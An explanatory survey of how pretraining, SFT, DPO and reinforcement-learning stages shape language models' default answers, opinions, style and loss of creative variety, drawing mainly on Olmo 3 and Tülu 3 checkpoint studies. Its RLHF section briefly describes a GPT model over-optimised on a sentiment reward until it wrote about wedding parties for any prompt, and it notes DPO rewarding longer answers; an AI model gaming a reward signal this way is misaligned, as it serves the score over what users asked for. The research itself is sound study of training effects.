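# Which training stage gives a language model its tastes, stated preferences and style

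## What are the stages of training, and what would it mean for one of them to give a model its tastes?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers then train it further, in several stages, until it answers questions as an assistant. The finished assistant has tastes. It keeps recommending the same few products, favours certain words, leans one way or another on contested questions, and writes in a style that regular users recognise. Developers choose some of these traits, but many are unintended. Researchers have begun to compare saved copies of a model from different points in its training to find out where such traits come from.

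Current assistants usually answer ketchup when asked to name a sauce, but pesto when asked to choose one. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found this switch in a panel of about a hundred models from all the major labs. Ketchup is probably the sauce mentioned most often in English text, which would explain the first answer. Pesto is harder to explain, since presumably no lab set out to build a model that likes it. That answer might come from food writing in the original training text, from the example answers used to turn the model into an assistant, or from a later round of grading that tended to favor slightly more interesting answers. Choosing between these explanations takes some knowledge of what each stage does.

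### What each stage rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar text (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Although the training objective treats a restaurant review and a spam page alike, the developers exercised some editorial judgment in choosing the data, before any assistant training begins. They gave extra weight to science and software pages, and in one example of their quality filter they threw out the bottom 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% seven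 times.

Midtraining keeps the same objective but changes the text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question-answering, much of it written by other models. About 6 billion of those tokens were instructions with answers, and about 8 billion were reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models produce before they answer. The model was then trained briefly on long documents. The result is called a base model, and all training after this point is called post-training. But the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on assistant-style text. Its midtraining mix even included the example answers that the same institute had used to train an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. A taste that appears in this base model therefore may not have come from people writing on the web.

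Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. The model trains on prompts $x$ paired with example answers $y$, and for each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training therefore pushes up every token in the example: the facts, but also the greeting, the bullet points and the choice of adjective. Everything else goes down, simply because probabilities must add up to one. The loss contains no bad answer to steer away from, and no way to copy what a writer knows without also copying how the writer sounds.

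Preference optimisation does use bad answers, or at least worse ones. For each prompt a person or a judge model compares two answers and marks one as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The older method first trains a reward model, a separate network that learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The assistant then writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, shifts its weights to maximise

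$$r(x, y) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. In theory, the best solution is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds on that result to do without a reward model. Its loss for one pair is

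$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, and the loss falls when the chosen answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that were not part of the comparison.

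DPO therefore trains on any difference between the two answers, intended or not. Length is the clearest example. A GPT model judged one set of Olmo 3 pairs, and in a fifth of them the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Models trained on such pairs become wordy, so the team capped the difference at 100 tokens in its chat data for the Instruct models.

The same text can also have opposite effects under the two losses, so knowing what is in a dataset is not enough to predict what a model will learn from it. Ettinger and colleagues gave an early Olmo 3 model more SFT on answers by Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Olmo model's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used those answers as the chosen side of DPO pairs, against answers from a tiny model in the Qwen3 family, the score rose instead, to 72.9.

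The last stage in these recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*. In place of a reward model, a program checks the answer: does the sum come out right, does the code pass its tests, does the reply have the three paragraphs that the user wanted? Olmo 3 uses a variant of an algorithm called GRPO for this. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

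$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, that group doesn't change the model. An adjective or an opinion gets no reward of its own here, but it can still become more likely if it appears in correct answers. The Olmo 3 team also dropped the KL penalty, so no term in the objective pulls the model back towards its starting point.

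"Verifiable" is slightly inaccurate for Olmo 3, because about a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning model, and nearly three in ten for its ordinary chat model, are general chat. Qwen3 32B judges the answers to those prompts and scores each from 0 to 1, so a judge model's taste can influence the model at this stage too.

### Pipelines with a saved model at every stage

Most companies release only the finished assistant, so outsiders can't tell what any one stage did. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are exceptions, because the institute published their post-training data and stage checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from the end of each stage. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's base model Llama 3.1. Olmo 3 starts from the institute's own base model, whose pretraining data is also public. Olmo 3 then splits into separate lines: Think reasons at length before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero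 skips SFT and DPO.

| Line | Starts from | Who wrote the SFT answers | Where the preference pairs come from | What scores the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 base | People, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models | Tülu 3's own SFT model and a pool of others, with GPT-4o as judge | Programs that check mathematics and instruction-following |
| Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 base | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 32B (chosen) against Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | Programs, plus Qwen3 32B for chat |
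| Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think after SFT | Many sources, with GPT-4.1 replacing older GPT answers | The same Qwen3 pairing without reasoning, plus GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs | Programs, plus Qwen3 32B for chat |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Olmo 3 base | None | None | Programs, plus a judge model in the chat versions |

In this table, other companies' models wrote most of the examples and, outside the program-checked tasks, determined most of the comparisons. Where a pair sets a large Qwen model against a small one, the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and nobody judged the individual answers.

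Instruct's SFT starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, because the team found that this raised scores. Comparing the base model with Instruct after SFT therefore shows the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, the first of them on about 2.3 million reasoning examples. Ettinger and colleagues saw no leftover reasoning traces in Instruct's answers, but subtler habits could still have survived.

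Developers also make choices that belong to no training stage, and their own tastes could decide them. The Olmo 3 team filtered out reasoning traces that reflected Chinese political values, and it picked checkpoints partly by "vibe tests", informal questions whose answers the staff read and compared. For the Instruct model, it ran the last stage from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but had the better vibe.

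### The traits in question

"Taste" covers several things that may well have different origins. The most basic is variety of output, meaning how much a model's responses differ when it is given the same prompt, say, sixteen times. A model may phrase one idea in many ways, so its wording can vary more than its content. A default answer is what a model gives when any answer would do, such as ketchup when asked to name a sauce. A recommendation looks similar but involves a judgment. For 26 of the 42 product categories in Parikh's brand questions, the brand that models most often recommended differed from the one they most often named.

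An opinion answers a question that facts alone cannot settle. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) contrast asking for the current rate of immigration with asking whether to stop immigration. They record a model's opinion on a topic as the probabilities that it supports, opposes or stays neutral, averaged over many questions. A model's statements about what it likes or wants for itself are related to opinions, but it is unclear what would make them true.

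Verbal habits are the words, sentence patterns and formatting a model favours whatever the subject. Character is the broadest trait and the hardest to define. It is the fairly stable personality, perhaps cheerful, dry or deferential, that a reader seems to find across unrelated conversations. Training data can contain very few examples that teach character explicitly. Of the roughly 2.3 million examples in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data, 290 are labelled as identity prompts.

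### What "this stage did it" can mean

People who attribute a trait to a training stage may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The easiest claim to support is about timing, that the trait first appears at that stage's checkpoint. A researcher can test this by asking each saved model the same question and noting where the answer changes. The evidence on pesto is of this sort. But the loss, the data, the learning rate and the staff's choice of which run to keep can all change between two checkpoints, and this test can't separate their effects. A stage's effect also depends on the training before it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied in meaning the outputs were at each Olmo 3 checkpoint. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line and only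 4% in the Think line. Think had already lost 62% at SFT, so it had less left to lose, and the two lines also used different preference data. Someone who had studied only one line would have misjudged DPO's effect in general.

A stronger claim, about intervention, is that changing the stage changes the trait. Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on the same base models with either WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks. With WildChat, the probability that a small Llama 3 model took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Because the starting model and method were the same, the choice of dataset caused the difference. But the datasets differ in topics, authors and much else, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.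 Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot replies in those conversations. This is plausible, but swapping whole datasets doesn't test it.

Showing that particular data or a particular reward produced the trait requires changing that ingredient while keeping the rest the same. Lambert and colleagues did this for some of Tülu 3's abilities. When they left the safety examples out of SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, stayed at 12.4. When they left out WildChat, the chat score dropped to 7.5 and the safety score rose slightly. The same design would work for tastes, although these experiments measured only benchmark scores. Parikh has no such experiment for pesto, and a search of the preference data found almost no brand recommendations. The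 judge models are the suspected cause, but this is mostly conjecture so far.

Saying that a stage "gave" a model a trait suggests that the stage introduced a disposition that no reasonable prompt would have drawn out of the earlier model. A stage may instead amplify a disposition the model already had. This looks like what happened with Olmo 3 7B, whose probability of choosing pesto was 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO. School mathematics offers a clearer parallel, in which post-training made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of one set of problems on the first try, but solved at least 94% of them at least once in sixteen tries. The finished Think model solved 93% on the first try.

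Or the stage may reveal a trait that was already at full strength, but only in certain settings. Parikh gave the base model under Tülu 3 the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", and it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. The base model already leaned towards Firefox when the text was worded as advice. A later stage that only taught the model to treat a user's question as a request for advice would make it recommend Firefox without changing what it had learned about browsers.

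Amplifying and revealing a trait can look identical in a chart of checkpoints, because in both cases the answer becomes more common after the stage. Prompting the base model can help tell them apart. If the stage only revealed the trait, some prompt should already get the answer from the base model about as often as the later model gives it, whereas if the stage amplified the trait, no prompt should work that well. A claim that a stage introduced a trait is even easier to overturn, because it depends on having failed to find the trait in the base model, and one better prompt could find it.

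## How can a taste be measured in a base model and in a chat model?

Anyone comparing checkpoints has to ask them all the same question, but base models don't respond to questions the way chat models do. The answers then have to be scored numerically, and two reasonable scoring methods can give opposite results for the same answers.

### Scoring the answers

Karouzos and colleagues had each Olmo 3 checkpoint answer every prompt 16 times and scored the variety of the answers in four ways. The simplest score, EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams), deals only with wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens. EAD divides the number of different n-grams in the answers, $U$, by the number to expect if all $T$ of them came at random from a vocabulary of size $V$:

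$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

When the vocabulary is much larger than the text, the denominator is close to $T$, so the score is roughly the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. Together, "The ship sank slowly" and "A vessel went down gradually" contain nine words with no repeats, so their single-word score is about 1, the maximum.

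Yet the two sentences mean the same thing. SBERT distance compares meanings with an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $K$ answers:

$$D_{\text{SBERT}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

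The two ship sentences should score near 0. If a model writes 16 stories, eight copies of one and eight of an unrelated one, 64 of the 120 pairs don't match, so the distance is 64/120, or about 0.53. With fifteen copies of one story and one of the other, only 15 pairs don't match, so the distance is about 0.13.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Arrange the cosines in a $K \times K$ matrix, divide by $K$, and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

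$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 for sixteen identical answers and 16 for sixteen unrelated ones. It is 2 when eight answers are identical and the other eight are copies of an unrelated answer, and 1.26 when fifteen are identical and one is unrelated. The score is easier to interpret than a distance, but agreement between it and the SBERT distance isn't independent confirmation, because both are calculated from the same cosine similarities.

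Embeddings are poor at detecting disagreement. "Immigration should rise" and "Immigration should fall" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together. Contradiction scoring instead uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair of answers gets a similarity $s_{ij} = P(\text{implies}) - P(\text{contradicts})$, averaged over both orders, and the diversity score is one minus the mean of $s_{ij}$. Answers that imply one another score 0, unrelated answers score 1, and a score above 1 means that the answers contradict each other on balance. If the classifier gave the immigration pair 0.9 for contradiction and 0.02 for implication in both orders, the score would be 1.88. The method is cruder for longer answers, because Karouzos and colleagues matched sentences by position,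 so the fourth sentence of one answer was compared with the fourth sentence of another even if they discussed different points. They also couldn't tell whether a high score meant that a model expressed several views or was incoherent.

The choice of diversity score can reverse a finding. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.24 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.74 in the finished Think model. SBERT distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.41 to 0.09. A researcher who reported only EAD would have concluded that post-training made the answers more varied.

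Some of the lost variety is also unwanted, such as wrong answers. When a program can check the answers, a researcher can compute the distance for all answers and again for only the correct ones. On one programming test, less than 10% of the total loss of variety came from narrowing among correct programs, and the rest came from the disappearance of wrong ones. On an instruction-following test, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss. Tastes can't be split this way because no choice of sauce is incorrect, but a researcher can discard replies that don't name a sauce.

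All these scores compare a model with itself. To compare a model with other models, Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked for a single word ("Name a tree") and calculated how surprising each answer $a$ was, given what all the other models had said:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $\text{count}(a)$ is how often the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is now the number of distinct answers. If the other models gave 800 answers of 10 kinds, with "oak" given 760 times and "maple" 7 times, oak scores $-\log_2(761/810) = 0.09$ bits and maple scores $-\log_2(8/810) = 6.66$ bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among other models. The added 1 keeps a new answer from getting an infinite score. A new answer would raise $V$ to 11 and score 9.66 bits. A model's overall score is the average over its answers,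 so a model that says oak seven times and maple once scores 0.91 bits for trees.

Matching exact words avoids a weakness of embeddings, which can pick up style as well as taste. In a pilot with free-form answers, an embedding score ranked Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, as the most unusual model because of its wordiness and formatting. With one-word answers, it ranked in the more conventional half. But the one-word limit also affects which names models give. Asked for a painter in one word, they mostly answer Picasso, while in free-form replies they most often name Vincent van Gogh, whose name doesn't fit the limit.

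With access to a model's weights, nobody needs to sample at all. The researcher fixes a few possible answers and reads the probability that the model gives to each. Every extra token lowers the total, so long names such as "Singapore Airlines" tend to score low however much the model favours them. For this reason Parikh's brand study compares two brands at the same stage, or one brand across stages. The usual summary is one answer's share of the two:

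$$\text{share}(A) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Comparing only the probabilities of the listed options can make a weak tendency look strong. If a model gives Firefox a probability of 0.2% and Chrome 0.1%, Firefox's share of their combined probability is 67%, although the model would almost never name either.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model choosing between labelled options with a single token follows the same formula as a standard economic model of choice, in which option $i$ has probability $e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$ and $u_i$ is its utility. The network's raw score for a label, its logit, can then serve as the option's utility. But any model that samples in the usual way fits the formula, even one that always picks option 1, so the fit can't show that the utility belongs to the option rather than its label. In the paper's tests, choices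 were coherent about the economic content but still shifted with the position of the options and with which options were offered.

Opinions need slightly different scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. Their agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the model's matches with each group. A model that matches Democrats on 60 questions, Republicans on 30 and neither on 10 gets 0.67, because the last 10 are not counted. A second model can label each free-text answer as supportive, neutral or opposed on the issue. Three supportive answers, six neutral and one opposed give a stance distribution of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Bhatia and colleagues record opinions in this form. The second model may label answers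 as neutral that a person would not, or the reverse, so a sample of its labels needs checking by hand.

### Why a base model is hard to ask

When a user asks a chat model to name a tree, special markers show where the question ends and the reply begins. A base model has only a piece of text to continue, so it might reasonably follow "Name a tree." with "Name a flower.", as a worksheet would.

Liu and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions work badly for measuring a base model's opinions. They gave survey questions to three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and took the option number with the highest logit as the answer. In every set of questions, each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so they discarded the base models' answers. If they had kept them, SFT would have seemed to transform the models' opinions, when much of the change would have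 come from the models learning to use the answer format.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output is a likely continuation and can't be taken as an honest attempt at an answer. A base model that continues "Answer:" with a wrong answer may be writing a textbook that prints the wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. The paper's argument concerns tests of reasoning. Tastes have no correct answer, so only part of the problem applies to them. A base model's probability for pesto is something like a forecast of what the writer of the text would choose, while a chat model's is about what the assistant itself will say. Comparing the two is still useful, as long as nobody treats the base model's figure as the opinion of an earlier version of the assistant.

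Researchers have several ways of coaxing an answer out of a base model.

| Method | Example | What it may distort |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" | The wording selects a kind of text, perhaps reviews or advertisements |
| Few-shot examples | Several questions with answers, then the real question | The examples have tastes of their own |
| Assistant-style opening | A question, then a reply that starts "I'd pick" | The opening rules out refusals and resembles chat transcripts |
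| Log-probabilities | The chances of "Firefox" and "Chrome" as the next word | The researcher chose the candidates, and the model might say neither |

Sentence completion is the most natural method for a base model, and the brand study used it to get its Firefox result. But with only 20 samples per sentence, a result of 13 in 20 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The pattern across categories is more convincing. In 16 categories, models recommend a different brand from the one they name. Phrasing the sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of these, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one.

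Few-shot prompting is an easy way to solve the format problem. After five questions with one-word answers, most base models will answer a sixth in one word. But the examples can also influence which word the model chooses. If the five answers are oak, rose, hammer, apple and blue, all of them are the first things that come to mind, so the most likely sixth answer is also an obvious one. Five stranger answers would probably lead to a stranger sixth. Varying the examples would show how much they affect the result.

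Parikh used log-probabilities to compare picks across checkpoints. Every stage got the same list of three brands, the question "Which one would you pick?" and a reply that began with "I'd pick". Parikh showed each list in both orders because base models favour the first brand on a list. This is probably the fairest of the comparisons, but it makes every model pick a brand, and chat models often don't. When the panel of finished assistants answered freely in a two-turn conversation, 17% of the replies contained no pick. When the question was just "Which running shoe brand would you pick?", with no instruction to give only a name, 58% named no brand. Parikh concluded that this version measured refusal more than preference.

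A question followed by "I'd pick" may also elicit older assistants' tastes from base models that, like Olmo 3's, saw those assistants' answers in midtraining. The model would have learned these tastes before any post-training. Testing a checkpoint from before midtraining would help show whether the chat-style text is responsible. If it is, the earlier checkpoint should show less of the effect.

In the census, Parikh measured the same base models in two ways and got very different results. Sampled as plain text, the base model under Tülu 3 gave the most common answer among assistants only 5% of the time. When Parikh instead ranked about six candidate answers by log-probability, every base model put that common answer first in more than half the categories. Sampling results depend on both which answer a model favours and whether it answers at all, while ranking compares only the candidates.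 Reporting only the sampling result could therefore make a base model seem to have almost no tastes, while reporting only the ranking could make its tastes seem almost fully formed.

### Settings that can look like tastes

Even with a chat model, some apparent preferences come from how the model is run, most obviously from the sampling temperature. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a choice the model would make 80% of the time at temperature 1 becomes 91% at 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every checkpoint, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. They checked the effect and found that their settings reduced the base model's variety in meaning by about 11%. That is small next to the 62% drop in the Think line at SFT, so temperature doesn't explain their result.

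Outsiders testing commercial models have less control. In the census, 47 of 105 routes to a model ignored a request for temperature 0, including those to every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. When the request worked, it sometimes removed most of a model's apparent originality. WizardLM-2, for example, dropped from 3.04 bits to 0.94. Results for the same model can also depend on where it is run. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits on Parikh's own machine, at reduced numerical precision, and 1.90 through a commercial service, and its most common answers matched in only 58 of 96 categories. If a researcher tested the base model on their own machine and the finished assistant through a service, a difference caused by the setup would look like an effect of training.

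Reasoning before answering matters too, but the evidence is mixed. Parikh tested 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their usual settings. The average rose from 1.54 bits to 2.10 with reasoning off. Karouzos and colleagues forced Olmo's Think models to skip their reasoning and concluded that this didn't bring variety back. That holds for most of their tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts, SBERT distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may come from failed summaries. When a Think model reasons before answering and an Instruct model doesn't, the two differ in more than their training data.

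Answer length can affect both wording and embedding scores. Karouzos and colleagues found that it didn't explain the differences in scores between tasks. Answers averaged 137 words on school mathematics and 142 words on a test of common misconceptions, but the scores were 0.128 and 0.262. Comparing tasks doesn't fully rule out an effect of length between two checkpoints on the same task.

The order of a list remains a problem after post-training. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large position biases in several of the 20 chat models they tested. They estimated the bias together with the preferences, using a model in which

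$$P(\text{choose } A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \alpha)$$

Each $\beta$ is the strength of the preference for one option, and $\alpha$ is the advantage of being listed first. Shuffling the order in each trial makes it possible to estimate $\alpha$ separately from the $\beta$ values. This works when the position bias is moderate. If a model picks the first option 95% of the time, its choices provide little information about its preferences.

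A model's written answers can also disagree with its log-probabilities, which is harder to explain. For most checkpoints in the brand study, the two measures agreed within a few points. Olmo 3 7B was an exception after DPO. Its log-probability share for the recommended brand rose from 37% after SFT to 51% after DPO, while the share in sampled answers rose only from 34% to 36%. The sampled share then reached 42% after reinforcement learning, so the stage that appears responsible for the change depends on the method. The rise of pesto described earlier is a log-probability result for this same model. That is a reason to check sampled answers, which are the only ones users see, before attributing the rise to DPO.

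### Does a one-word answer deserve to be called a preference?

Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. Because a preference must be stable, a single answer of "pesto" is weak evidence of one. The evidence is stronger if the answer stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it.

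Some answers stay the same when the question is reworded. Parikh reworded the request for a recommendation twice for 14 models, and their most common brand stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. Dropping the instruction to reply with only a name had a larger effect, changing the most common recommendation in 31% of categories. Individual models kept their own favourite 60% of the time, while two halves of the same runs agreed 82% of the time. Synonyms can also change the answer. Diamond was 30% of the answers for "a gemstone" and 88% for "a precious stone".

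*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of rewording and of changing the deployment context, the setting in which the model is told it is working. Rewording produced a statistically significant shift in 10% of comparisons, and a new context did so in 37%. This suggests that a paraphrase check is worth doing, but that stability across contexts is harder to achieve than stability under rewording. Comparisons between training stages usually use no system prompt, while a commercial assistant normally runs with a long one, so a taste found in a bare checkpoint may not show up in the product.

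*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies between answers to different forms of question, and finds that the results also depend on the choice of model. It notes that people, too, are inconsistent about what they would pay for things. The test should therefore be whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, which requires asking people the same questions.

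Another test is whether a model chooses what it claims to prefer. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows from economics the distinction between stated preferences, the general principles a model endorses, and revealed preferences, its choices in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the two match in 24 models. It ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, once from direct comparisons and once from 3,000 moral dilemmas, then correlated the two rankings. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the direct comparisons and the analysis left those answers out. When models could also stay neutral on the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

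The better match, 0.7, covers only the replies in which a model stated a preference, so it doesn't show that models' stated preferences generally match their choices. Neutral answers made up at least 48% of replies to the direct comparisons, and close to 100% for some models. Forcing models to choose had made these neutral cases look like preferences. Putting a model's own stated ranking into the system prompt didn't reliably improve the match, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

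Wang and colleagues object that a dilemma of this kind is still hypothetical, because the model never has to act on its answer. In their experiments, the model named its choice on the first line and then had to do the task, such as sorting a list, writing metaphors or answering a stranger's question. They tested consistency by looking for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and found fewer of them in more capable models. Some of the preferences were strong. The gap between the best-liked and least-liked types of question was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means the model would choose the best-liked type over the least-liked about 97% of the time.

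This is better evidence than an answer alone, but it is persuasive by analogy with experiments on people, who care what they end up doing. The model still makes its choice in one line of text, before it does any of the work. The work can affect that choice only if the model has learned that choosing a task commits it to doing that task, and if it in some sense responds to that prospect. Stable, cycle-free choices are consistent with this, but a fixed habit of naming certain kinds of task would also produce them.

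This test is the best available check on whether an answer is a preference, but it is also of little use before post-training, because a base model could name the alphabetising task on one line and continue with another test question on the next. For base models, researchers have to rely on how likely an answer is across several wordings, orders and kinds of text.

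## At which stage does creative writing lose its variety?

Stories work better than questions about sauces for testing a base model, because it can continue a story without recognising that anyone has asked it for something. Researchers can therefore compare it with later checkpoints on fairly even terms. Variety is also useful in fiction, since a novelist who asks for ten plots wants ten different ones.

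Most of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from the Olmo models. In these models, SFT and DPO both make stories more alike, while RLVR changes them very little. Researchers disagree about whether SFT or DPO reduces variety more, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured it.

### The first suspect was RLHF

Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, found that text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, was more repetitive than davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave individual tokens a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned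 model's fiction was repetitive too. When Janus had it continue a story told by a lawyer whom a chatbot had hired, the lawyer kept leaving just as the story got going.

Janus called this mode collapse, a term for outputs that concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable. Raising the temperature didn't fix it. At 1.9, the text stayed close to the stock answer at first but soon became incoherent. Changing a sentence halfway through didn't help much either, because the model usually returned to the same ending.

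Janus mistakenly attributed text-davinci-002's habits to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference optimisation that trains a reward model on people's judgments. Janus discussed these habits "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody objected. Several credible sources later told Janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on the model, and Janus put a correction at the top of the post. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on answers that people had rated highly, which is closer to SFT. Janus's observations stood, but as evidence about that kind of training instead of RLHF.

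RLHF can have the same effect, though. Paul Christiano told Janus about a GPT model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment. Its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt was.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of two base models on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were much less varied. Kirk and Mediratta distinguished variety among answers to one prompt from variety among answers to different prompts. That distinction matters a great deal for stories, which they didn't test.

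In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) drew another distinction, between how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are and how much its complete outputs differ. A model could have many likely options for nearly every word and still end every story with a wedding. The researchers found that SFT and reward-based training affect these two kinds of variety differently. Karouzos and colleagues read the paper as attributing the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward stage.

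### Olmo 3's stories narrow mostly at SFT

The broadest comparison so far, by Karouzos and colleagues, covers 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, contested topics and stories. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety in meaning (SBERT distance).

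| Line | Tasks | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All 15 | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Think | Stories | −56% | −6% | −1% | 37% |
| Instruct | All 15 | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Instruct | Stories | −49% | −9% | −4% | 37% |
| RL-Zero | All 15 | No SFT | No DPO | −7% | 93% |
| RL-Zero | Stories | No SFT | No DPO | About 0 | About 100% |

In creative writing, SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety in both lines. In the Instruct line, DPO did not remove much variety from stories. Its large average loss comes from other tasks, such as summarising news articles, where it removed 53% of the base model's variety, and predicting the output of a program, where it removed 63%.

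By the Vendi score, sixteen stories from the base model are as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from either finished model are as varied as 2.6. Reasoning before writing explains little of Think's loss of variety. When the researchers made the finished model skip its reasoning, the distance between its stories rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model.

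The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow fiction. But none of these models was rewarded for creative writing, and a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Most likely, the training barely changed their fiction. A reward for stories could still narrow them, as the wedding parties show.

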